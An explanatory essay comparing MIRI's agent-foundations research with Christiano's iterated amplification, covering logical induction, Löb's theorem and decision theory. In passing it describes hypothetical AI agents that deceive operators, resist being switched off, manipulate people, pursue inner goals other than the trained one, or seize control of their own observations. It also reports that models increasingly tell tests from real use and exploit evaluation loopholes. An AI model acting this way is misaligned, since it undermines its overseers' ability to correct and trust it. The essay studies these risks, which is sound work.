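# Highly reliable agent design and iterated amplification: two research bets on AI alignment compared

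## What were the two bets, and what problem were both meant to solve?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. From about 2014, two research programmes competed for the attention of the small community working on it. One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers wanted to develop a mathematical theory of reasoning and decision-making first, so that whoever built a very capable AI would understand what they were building. The other came from Paul Christiano, who by 2018 was working at the AI company OpenAI. He took existing machine learning methods as given and looked for a way to train safe systems with them. Both programmes were bets because researchers were committing scarce time to a guess about how powerful AI would arrive and what would make it safe.

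The two sides defined "alignment" slightly differently. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In April 2018, Christiano defined alignment by motive, calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, but the owner prefers oranges. By Christiano's definition, the assistant is aligned but has made a mistake. Better information would make it more useful, but not more aligned. Christiano thought his definition and MIRI's were basically the same, and for most purposes they are, though some readers objected that his left out problems they considered urgent, such as helping people work out what they value.

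MIRI's agenda breaks the task into three questions. How can designers build an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) that reliably pursues the goals they give it? How can they formally specify goals that are worth pursuing? How can they ensure the agent helps its programmers improve it, given that early versions will certainly contain mistakes? The third question concerns corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction from its operators and to help with it.

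### How machine learning works, and why a trained network is opaque

Ordinary software does what it does because a programmer wrote the instructions. In machine learning the programmer writes a procedure that finds the instructions. The usual raw material is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Every connection has a number attached, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers choose a measure of how badly the network is doing, the loss, and then run an algorithm called gradient descent. It works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction. For a single weight *w*, a loss *L* and a small step size *η*, the rule is:

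new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*)

Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers now build a general-purpose system by first pre-training a network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months. They then adapt it to particular uses in post-training.

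Much post-training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the network produces some behaviour without a correct answer to copy and receives a score (the reward). The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects which outputs people prefer. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

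The developers end up with a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read, which is what researchers mean when they call a network opaque. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built". His colleague Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a system summarises a financial document, its makers do not know at any precise level why it picks one word over another. Opacity comes in degrees. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million recognisable concepts inside one medium-sized model, but Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the inner workings of models as "poorly understood".

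Opacity matters more if the network has goals of its own. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out that gradient descent searches through possible weights for a network that does well, and that it could find a network that itself searches. This network might consider possible plans and pick those that score highly on some internal objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser; a plainer name is inner optimiser.

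Their toy example is an agent trained in mazes, which gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and designers cannot tell from the training scores which objective the agent has acquired. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. This is a thought experiment, and Hubinger and colleagues conceded that the conditions under which training produces inner optimisers were very poorly understood. But it illustrates how designers could fail even without choosing the wrong training objective, because they could choose the right one and get a network that pursues something else.

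### The MIRI bet

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) was MIRI's name for its central line of work. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2017, called it an attempt to describe the basic aspects of reasoning and decision-making in a "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying way". Together, these descriptions would form a full description of an AI that reasons and acts in pursuit of some goal in the world, leaving aside how much computing power it would need. The topics include how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, and how far it can trust reasoning by a more capable agent. HRAD is part of "agent foundations", the wider body of theory on idealised agents.

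Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve, and another of precisely why the practical system should be expected to solve it. They accepted that the second account would have to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems existed, but they thought the theoretical work of stating the problem could begin straight away.

### The Christiano bet

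In a November 2016 essay, Christiano started from what he called "prosaic" AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Prosaic AGI would replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, using known techniques, more computing power and a lot of tinkering. Prosaic AI alignment is work on aligning such systems.

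His best-known proposal for doing so is iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method and reports tests of it on small algorithmic problems. In the amplification step, a human takes a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into smaller questions, gives those to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. In the distillation step, a new version of the AI learns to produce the combined answers by itself. The cycle then repeats with the better AI as the assistant.

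People often run three things together here, and most of the confusion about whether "Christiano's side won" comes from doing so.

The prosaic assumption is a claim about how powerful AI will be built, and it could be true even if every existing proposal for aligning such AI fails. Christiano did not need to be confident in the assumption. In 2016 he put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent, which he considered ample reason to work on aligning it.

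Iterated amplification has grown from one scheme into a family of them. Many of the designs in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on it. The simplest of these repeatedly trains a model to imitate a human who can consult that model. The research group AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, and its summary, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, reports his view that the work probably shares subproblems with whatever turns out to matter later, "even if iterated amplification isn't the answer".

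The safety training that AI companies carry out today is mostly neither of these. RLHF needs a person who can judge an output. Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks where no single person can take in enough to do that, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Christiano also worked on RLHF, which makes the two easier to confuse. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training with others in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of any one does less damage. The term "distillation" can also mislead, because in the industry it usually means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, whereas in Christiano's scheme the model learns from a human working with copies of that same model.

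So the success of large neural networks counts in favour of the prosaic assumption, and says very little about iterated amplification.

### What both sides believed

In 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, listed the intuitions behind each position, starting with four that she thought the two sides shared.

Weak orthogonality is the claim that a highly intelligent agent can have a silly goal. The usual example is an enormously capable agent that maximises the number of paperclips. A more everyday example is a route planner, which finds the quickest way to a hospital or to a bank robbery equally well. Taylor's version also includes the stronger claim that a mind picked more or less at random, for instance by brute-force search, would have values very different from human ones.

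Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will by default take similar intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and deceiving their operators. A machine built only to compute digits of pi has reason to acquire more computers, which would let it compute more digits, and to avoid being switched off, which would stop it from computing any. Soares and Fallenstein base their whole account of the danger on this claim. Christiano's example was an automated company that learns by reinforcement to maximise profit. It would sell cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy and extort or manipulate people, because those things can increase profit too.

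Edge instantiation is a problem that can arise when a powerful agent maximises a goal that sounds reasonable. In *Edge instantiation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls Bill Hibbard's suggestion that designers give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. The agent could reach this outcome without misreading its instructions, because if more faces score higher and smaller faces leave room for more, the best size is the smallest that still counts as a face. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme.

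Patch resistance is the claim that simple fixes for such problems mostly recreate them somewhere else. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the building because more water scores higher. The designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It stays within this limit but builds other agents, which flood the building. The designers then count four buckets as complete success and give no credit for more, but the agent keeps refilling the cauldron because this raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If *X* is the best option by the agent's criterion and the designers add a penalty that rules it out, the next-best option may be whatever most resembles *X* without triggering the penalty. The wiki entry *patch resistant* adds that calling a problem patch resistant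 does not mean that it has no solution.

None of the four premises is an experimental result, and they depend on one another. Yudkowsky acknowledges, for example, that edge instantiation assumes orthogonality. The cauldron and smiley-face examples also presuppose an agent that searches hard for the maximum of an explicit objective, and a trained network need not be one. Amodei observed that some people find the theoretical arguments for deceit and power-seeking compelling, while others find them laughably unconvincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides some milder evidence. It found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, which is at least the kind of behaviour one would expect from patch resistance. The premises do not help anyone choose between MIRI and Christiano, though someone who rejects all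 four has little reason to fund either.

### Where they parted

Taylor framed the disagreement as whether researchers should try to align "messy" AGI or develop "principled" AGI. Messy AGI is the kind found through gradient descent or brute-force search. Principled AGI would be based on theories similar to Bayesian probability theory, the mathematics of how a reasoner should revise its beliefs given new evidence.

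A disagreement over who would use the results lies behind this. Christiano wanted methods that could turn whatever AI technique was working best into an aligned system of about the same power. Such a system would be competitive, meaning it would cost little more and perform little worse than an unaligned one built with the same techniques. Yudkowsky, however, said in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project" at a late stage with results to make its AI safe. He said its builders would need to have worked with a high level of concern from the start.

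Messy and principled designs can overlap. Taylor noted that a principled design could include messy components if its designers restricted what those components could do. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the agenda, reportedly expected that if anyone managed to build an aligned AGI, it would mix ordinary narrow machine learning with parts that look nothing like it.

Taylor put "MIRI" in quotation marks because people in the organisation have differing views. She used "the MIRI view" to mean some combination of what Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein thought, which she judged similar enough to treat together. AI Impacts reported that many of the disagreements between Christiano and MIRI were messy and that nobody had yet made them precise.

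### The founding texts

- **2014:** Soares and Fallenstein write MIRI's technical research agenda.
- **November 2016:** Christiano publishes his essay on prosaic AI alignment.
- **2017:** Taylor lists the intuitions on each side of the disagreement.
- **2017:** Dewey publishes his assessment of HRAD.
- **April 2018:** Christiano publishes his definition of alignment.
- **October 2018:** Christiano and colleagues publish the paper on iterated amplification.

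## What does highly reliable agent design study, and what has it proved?

MIRI's agenda divides HRAD into four topics. "Realistic world-models" is about how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, and "decision theory" is about what makes an action the best one available. "Logical uncertainty" is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. "Vingean reflection" is reasoning reliably about an agent more capable than oneself. All four are easiest to understand through AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly intelligent agent, because each concerns something AIXI leaves out.

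### AIXI, an ideal agent outside its world

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that receives a stream of bits one at a time and predicts the next one. It considers every computer program that could be producing the stream, discards those that got earlier bits wrong, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits. A ten-bit program therefore counts eight times as much as a thirteen-bit one. This weighting is a precise version of the advice to prefer simple explanations.

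In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It follows whichever plan does best on average across the programs that fit its experience:

best plan = the plan *π* that maximises Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*)) × *R*(*π*, *p*)

The sum runs over every program *p* that would have produced what the agent has seen so far, given its past actions. *R*(*π*, *p*) is the total reward the plan would earn if *p* were the real world. No computer can do this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. Hutter intended AIXI as a gold standard for judging agents that people could build.

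The problem with AIXI is that it interacts with the world from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can change the way it chooses actions. But a real AI runs on a computer, and somebody can drop that computer or edit its memory.

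The boundary also leaks in the other direction. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillator. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on the motherboard as a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the "relevant" parts of the circuit.

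AIXI also has a mathematical problem, because it is harder to compute than the environments it considers. It considers every environment that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the right answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains what happens when an environment contains a second AIXI. The true environment lies outside the class that the first AIXI considers, so all its hypotheses are false and the usual proofs that it will learn no longer apply. An AIXI that tried to model a world containing its own hardware would have the same problem.

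MIRI researchers found a partial fix in 2015. They gave the agent and its hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The oracle avoids paradox by sometimes answering at random. With it, an AIXI-like agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can hold true beliefs about a world that contains agents as powerful as itself. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, which real agents lack.

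### Logical uncertainty and the price of a digit of pi

Suppose a ball drops into a box containing a complex machine and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is inside will be unsure which chute the ball will come out of, and probability theory handles this kind of uncertainty well. But someone who knows exactly how the machine works could still be unsure, because working out the ball's path takes too long. Standard probability theory does not account for this second kind of uncertainty.

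*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the point with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. In probability theory, anything that follows from a claim must be at least as probable as that claim, so a reasoner certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this difficulty by 1950.

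Their solution treats beliefs as prices. For each mathematical sentence, imagine a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 30 per cent must buy or sell its shares at 30 cents. Meanwhile a slow "deductive process" publishes theorems, a few more each day. Traders look at the prices so far and place orders. The central definition then has two parts:

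- A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains have none. On each day, the calculation values the trader's holdings in every way that is still consistent with the theorems published by then.
- A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time the trader needs to decide its orders on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

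Garrabrant and colleagues call any such market a logical inductor. A market that kept pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would not qualify, because a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, make 50 cents on every further share forever. The trader would have risked only what it spent before the proof.

Digits of pi make a better test, because the right price there is neither 0 nor 1. The digits have to be very distant, since a trader has time on day *n* to calculate the *n*th digit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that by *n* = 4 the position is already too large to write out.

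Suppose the market persistently prices "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents, and 7s turn up one time in ten with no pattern that an efficient trader can spot. A trader who sells ten of these shares collects $1.50 and expects to pay out $1. To keep its losses bounded, it stakes only a small part of its money at a time and waits for the deductive process to settle those digits before it bets again. Its winnings then grow without limit. If the price were stuck at 6 cents, a similar trader would profit in the same way by buying. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents before anyone has calculated the digits. When the deductive process reaches a digit, the price of that digit's share goes to $1 or zero.

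Self-reference gives a reason to doubt that an unexploitable market can exist. Take a sentence that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents". It is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy, and false otherwise, so they should sell. No price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that any trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

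The existence proof uses the same trick. Very roughly, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader", then searches each day for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. The theorem is that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of beliefs satisfies the criterion.

It follows that prices converge and, in the limit, obey the laws of probability. If they kept swinging, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. A logical inductor can also learn patterns before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but becomes extremely slow on larger inputs, and nobody can prove the general rule. For large enough *n*, the market will by day *n* give a probability near 1 to the claim that the program's output on input *n* is one of those three numbers, even if running the program to check would take vastly longer. Garrabrant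 and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

They also collected 17 properties that researchers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others followed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning. No algorithm can have all 17, because some contradict each other. For example, no computable method with the properties they kept can also become certain of every true generalisation as it sees more confirmed examples.

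The algorithm is close to useless as software, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and does not choose which questions deserve thought. Its guarantees concern what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. One theorem shows that if someone set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, the resulting sequence of beliefs would still satisfy the criterion, so the guarantees don't protect a user who needs an answer that day.

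### Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle

An AI that improves itself, or designs a successor, has to judge a system more capable than itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that it cannot do this by predicting everything the successor will do, because a successor it could predict completely would be no smarter than it is. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem by contrasting a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might verify that the drone will obey its rules of engagement, but anyone who appoints the artificial general to run a war must trust its judgement in situations nobody has foreseen.

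Mathematical proof is the natural way to get very high confidence in such a successor. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system *T*, such as the standard axioms for whole numbers, and acts only on what it can prove. It is deciding whether to build a successor that also uses *T*.

1. The agent reads the successor's code and confirms that the successor will take an action only after finding a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
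2. The agent can therefore prove that if the successor takes action *b*, then *T* proves "*b* is safe".
3. The agent wants to conclude that if the successor takes action *b*, then *b* is safe.
4. To get there, it needs the extra premise that if *T* proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*" only when *T* already proves *S* itself.
6. The agent can therefore obtain the premise in step 4 only for actions that it could have proved safe directly, without mentioning the successor at all.

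This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent can approve a successor whose every action it has checked in advance, but the Vingean principle rules out that case.

Löb's theorem seems counterintuitive at first, since people who use arithmetic generally believe that whatever it proves is true. It follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", and add to *T* the assumption that *S* is false. The enlarged system can then prove that *T* does not prove *S*. But if *T* does not prove *S*, adding "*S* is false" to *T* creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. The assumption that *S* is false therefore contradicts *T*, which means that *T* proves *S*.

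One partial solution is to give the first agent a stronger formal system than its successor. An agent that uses *T* plus the axiom "whatever *T* proves is true" can trust a successor that uses only *T*. But that successor must give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation loses some reasoning power.

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to prevent the system from modifying part of itself. Milawa is a theorem prover with a small initial verifier, the component that checks proofs. A user can replace the verifier with a more powerful one after proving that the new verifier accepts only theorems the old one would also accept. The code that swaps verifiers stays fixed, so no proof has to cover it. This works for a tool that checks mathematics, but an AI acting in the world might be able to alter the protected code, so the design relies on the same boundary between agent and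 environment that made AIXI unrealistic.

A third route uses probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein reported that early probabilistic logics faced many of the same obstacles. Logical induction did better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists, among a logical inductor's properties, strong trust in its own reasoning process. The inductor expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, and it learns this by induction from its record, without an axiom stating that it is sound. This is a real advance on the self-reference problem, but it covers a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs about mathematics. It is also guaranteed only eventually, while an agent deciding whether to switch on a successor needs to be right the first time.

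### Does anyone need to solve this in advance?

Christiano thought not, and gave his reasons in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Suppose an agent shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. Judging whether it would be good to build a successor is just another estimate, and by assumption the agent's estimates are not predictably too optimistic or too pessimistic. The agent will therefore be as careful as we would want. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they didn't, they could safely leave it to a human-level AI.

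He considered the objection that self-modification needs unusually high confidence, because one mistake in a long series of changes could be permanent. He answered that the series need not be long. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, which would make the original work obsolete, so the relevant number of changes is in the tens rather than the billions. He added that earlier versions could monitor later ones. A dangerous bug would have to subtly change the program's aim while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended, and he expected such bugs to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

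Christiano doubted that an AI built with a gap in its logic would pass the gap on to every successor. He argued that a reasoner that is trying to make accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns of reasoning produce them, and that people seem to have arrived at the rules of logic in much this way. People also have no axiom of self-trust. He thought an agent should treat its own past judgement as strong evidence that further evidence can overturn, much like the opinion of a wise colleague.

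*Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, the reply from MIRI's side, conceded that if the first agent shared our values, reasoned as well as we do and had a clean design that its makers understood, then ten or twenty monitored improvements would have a good chance of working. Twenty improvements of 30 per cent each compound to a factor of about 190. The resulting agent might then be able to work out for itself how to go further safely.

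The disagreement was about how to get that first agent. The writer wanted justified confidence that it was pursuing the goals its makers gave it and that it would reason correctly about surprising problems it had not been tested on. Yudkowsky was mostly worried about the goals, while the writer was more worried about the reasoning. Even if the agent proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians admired the proofs, this might reveal little about how it would behave when it discovered that its basic picture of physics was wrong, or when it first had to reason about itself as a physical object. Humans cope tolerably with strange situations, but natural selection may have made them robust in ways that an engineered mind would lack.

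Yudkowsky imagined an AI that used ordinary uncertain reasoning for most purposes and something close to formal proof for the few steps where an error would be catastrophic. An unsigned response published alongside his essay agrees that the AI's goals are the main difficulty, but doubts that stable self-modification has much to do with them.

Christiano had the stronger argument on the narrow point. Once both sides agree that a well-understood, aligned, human-level agent could probably manage its own improvement, the Löbian obstacle is no longer the main problem. But he assumes such an agent exists, and his argument doesn't help anyone build one. The MIRI-side writer expected to spend more time on a wider range of approaches to self-improvement, while still working on ones that use something like formal proof.

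### Decision theory and the twin

Choosing the best action means listing the options, working out what would happen under each, and taking the one with the best result. The second step is difficult for a deterministic program because it will produce exactly one output, so considering any other option means imagining that the program does something it does not do.

A prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of yourself shows why this matters. You and the copy are in separate rooms. Each of you chooses to cooperate or defect, and neither can affect the other's choice. Suppose your payoffs are as follows.

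| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $200 | $0 |
| You defect | $300 | $100 |

Causal decision theory, the standard approach among those that look at an action's physical effects, recommends defecting. Your choice can't affect your twin's, so the theory treats the twin's choice as fixed. Defecting then leaves you $100 better off whether the twin cooperates or defects. Both players reason this way, so each leaves with $100.

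Yudkowsky and Soares set out an alternative called functional decision theory in 2017. Under this theory, you choose the output of your decision procedure that would have the best results, given that the same output will appear wherever that procedure is running. Your twin is running the same procedure, so you each get $200 if it outputs "cooperate" and $100 if it outputs "defect". You should therefore cooperate, according to the theory.

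Cooperating can be better even if the copy is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein ask what to do if the other player matches you only 98 per cent of the time. Suppose it runs your procedure, but a random fault reverses its choice in the other 2 per cent of cases. Cooperating is then worth 0.98 × $200 + 0.02 × $0 = $196, while defecting is worth 0.98 × $100 + 0.02 × $300 = $104. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the match is above 75 per cent. Against a stranger whose choice has no connection with your procedure, functional decision theory recommends defecting.

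Another established view, evidential decision theory, also favours cooperation here, because your cooperating is good evidence that your twin will cooperate. It can disagree with functional decision theory when choices are correlated for a reason other than a shared decision procedure. Suppose that people who slept well tend to cooperate, and that both players stayed in the same quiet hotel. An evidential reasoner might treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other player will cooperate. A functional reasoner would not, because the other player's choice does not depend on the procedure the reasoner is running.

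This verdict about the twin is easy to accept because the two programs are obviously connected. A general theory would need a way to identify such connections, including whether a program counts as a copy if it is written in another language or reaches the same answer by different steps. It would also need a way to reason from false suppositions. If your procedure in fact outputs "cooperate", then "my procedure outputs 'defect'" is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. People seem to manage such reasoning informally. A mathematician can say something sensible about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. But Soares and Fallenstein, who called these suppositions logical counterfactuals, considered them an open problem, and Garrabrant and colleagues thought it unclear whether logical induction handled them. Until somebody solves this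 problem, functional decision theory is a principle with clear implications in some cases, but not a procedure that one could program for every case.

The theorems are solid in one area. Bárász and colleagues, who included both Yudkowsky and Christiano, studied players that can read each other's source code. One such player is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let *S* be the statement that both cooperate. If *S* is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes *S* true. The formal system can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*". By Löb's theorem it therefore proves *S*, and both programs cooperate.

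The theorem that prevents an agent from trusting its successor thus allows two agents to trust each other, even if different people wrote their code. An unconditional defector can't exploit such a program, because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. The result assumes that both players can search for proofs as long as necessary and see each other's exact code.

### Embedded Agency

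By the late 2010s MIRI's researchers had begun to describe these as aspects of one problem. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, identify "Embedded Agency", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, as the most recent and comprehensive description of parts of the agenda. "Embedded Agency" is organised around the idea that standard theories of rational agents stop working when the agent is part of its environment and made of the same stuff. Such an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it, and it has to reason about itself as it would about any other physical object.

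From this angle, the old topic of logical uncertainty becomes a consequence of size, because an agent inside the world is too small to have the computing power to follow every implication of its beliefs. The puzzle of counterfactuals in decision theory arises because the agent's own choice is one of the facts about the world that it is modelling. Vingean reflection falls under "robust delegation", which covers any case where one agent relies on another that may be more capable, including humans who rely on an AI.

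Demski and Garrabrant also gave more prominence to a problem they called subsystem alignment, in which the parts of an agent work toward different goals. If one part searches for good solutions, it may end up with aims of its own. This is the problem of inner optimisers, and on this topic at least, people who studied idealised agents and people who studied trained networks shared a concern.

The reframing proved nothing by itself, but it made clearer what a new theorem should accomplish, and some recent work addresses problems that AIXI left open. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter took up the problem of world-models by asking what happens if AIXI stops treating its own actions as special and predicts the whole history, actions included, as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed that this version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

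In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment sends the same digit back. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns this rule, even though a person would quickly spot it. These actions follow no computable pattern, and because the predictor models actions and responses together, difficulty predicting the actions can make its predictions of the responses worse.

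A small change to the original predictor fixes much of this problem. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 at each step lets the predictor eventually learn any deterministic environment from this class, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, though the question is open.

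Both theorems assume the worst about the agent's actions. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that defeats it, so we don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in practice. The results are modest but useful, because people had long taken AIXI's failure for granted, and the theorems state when it occurs.

Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective-oracle version of AIXI "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)", partly because a program that runs forever can approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely. That is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. But this version has a serious limitation: it describes an agent with unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves itself.

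Wyeth and Hutter are less enthusiastic about a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, which describes an agent as nothing more than some of the bits in the computation that makes up the universe. This seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt whether it is a useful theory of intelligence.

### What is proved and what is only defined

Several of the agenda's questions have no theorems yet, and for some it is still unclear what one would try to prove. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. The agent's best model of the world is a computer program, and some patterns in the running program correspond to atoms. The problem, which they call ontology identification, is how the agent should find those patterns,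 and what it should do if it learns that the world runs on quantum mechanics, in which nothing corresponds exactly to the atoms in its definition. Rewarding the agent for each diamond it observes would avoid the problem, but the agent might then get the most reward by taking control of its own observations.

They also asked for an embedded counterpart to Solomonoff's predictor. This would require specifying which possible worlds contain a given agent, how to compare the simplicity of those worlds, and how to score the agent's performance. Solomonoff had answered the equivalent questions for a predictor outside the world. The table lists the theorems in each area alongside what researchers have so far only named or described.

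| Topic | Proved | Defined or still open |
|---|---|---|
| World-models | With a reflective oracle, an agent can reason about environments that contain its equals. A rescaled joint predictor learns deterministic environments. | Which worlds contain a given agent; how to locate its goals in its model of the world; all of this with limited computing power. |
| Logical uncertainty | A computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. | A method that is fast enough to use and chooses what to think about. |
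| Vingean reflection | A consistent formal system cannot endorse its own proofs in general. Logical inductors come to trust their future beliefs. | A rule for approving smarter successors that needs no protected core and loses no strength over generations. |
| Decision theory | Programs that search for proofs about each other can cooperate without being open to exploitation. | Logical counterfactuals, and therefore functional decision theory as a general procedure. |
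| Subsystem alignment | No comparable general theorem. | How to build an agent from powerful parts that do not work against the whole. |

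## Why might theory have to come first?

MIRI's theorems mostly describe agents that nobody could build, so the case for HRAD needs a reason to expect this kind of theory to make real systems safer. MIRI's researchers gave several, often in conversations and blog comments, and other people did much of the work of turning them into arguments with premises.

### Dewey's reconstruction and Soares's corrections

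Daniel Dewey and others at Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for HRAD. Their more detailed versions were hard to follow and persuaded few of the staff, so Dewey fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, designers will probably make many mistakes.
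3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Therefore, designers who lack such a description will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe.

This argument is for basic science, the kind of work that Faraday, Maxwell and Turing did, and it does not depend on AI failing in any particular way. Such work has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted. It can also help engineers by giving them a language for stating what a system will do in different circumstances and by improving their tests.

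Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying as descriptions of good reasoning, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they have some description of what it is doing that makes them confident it is aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

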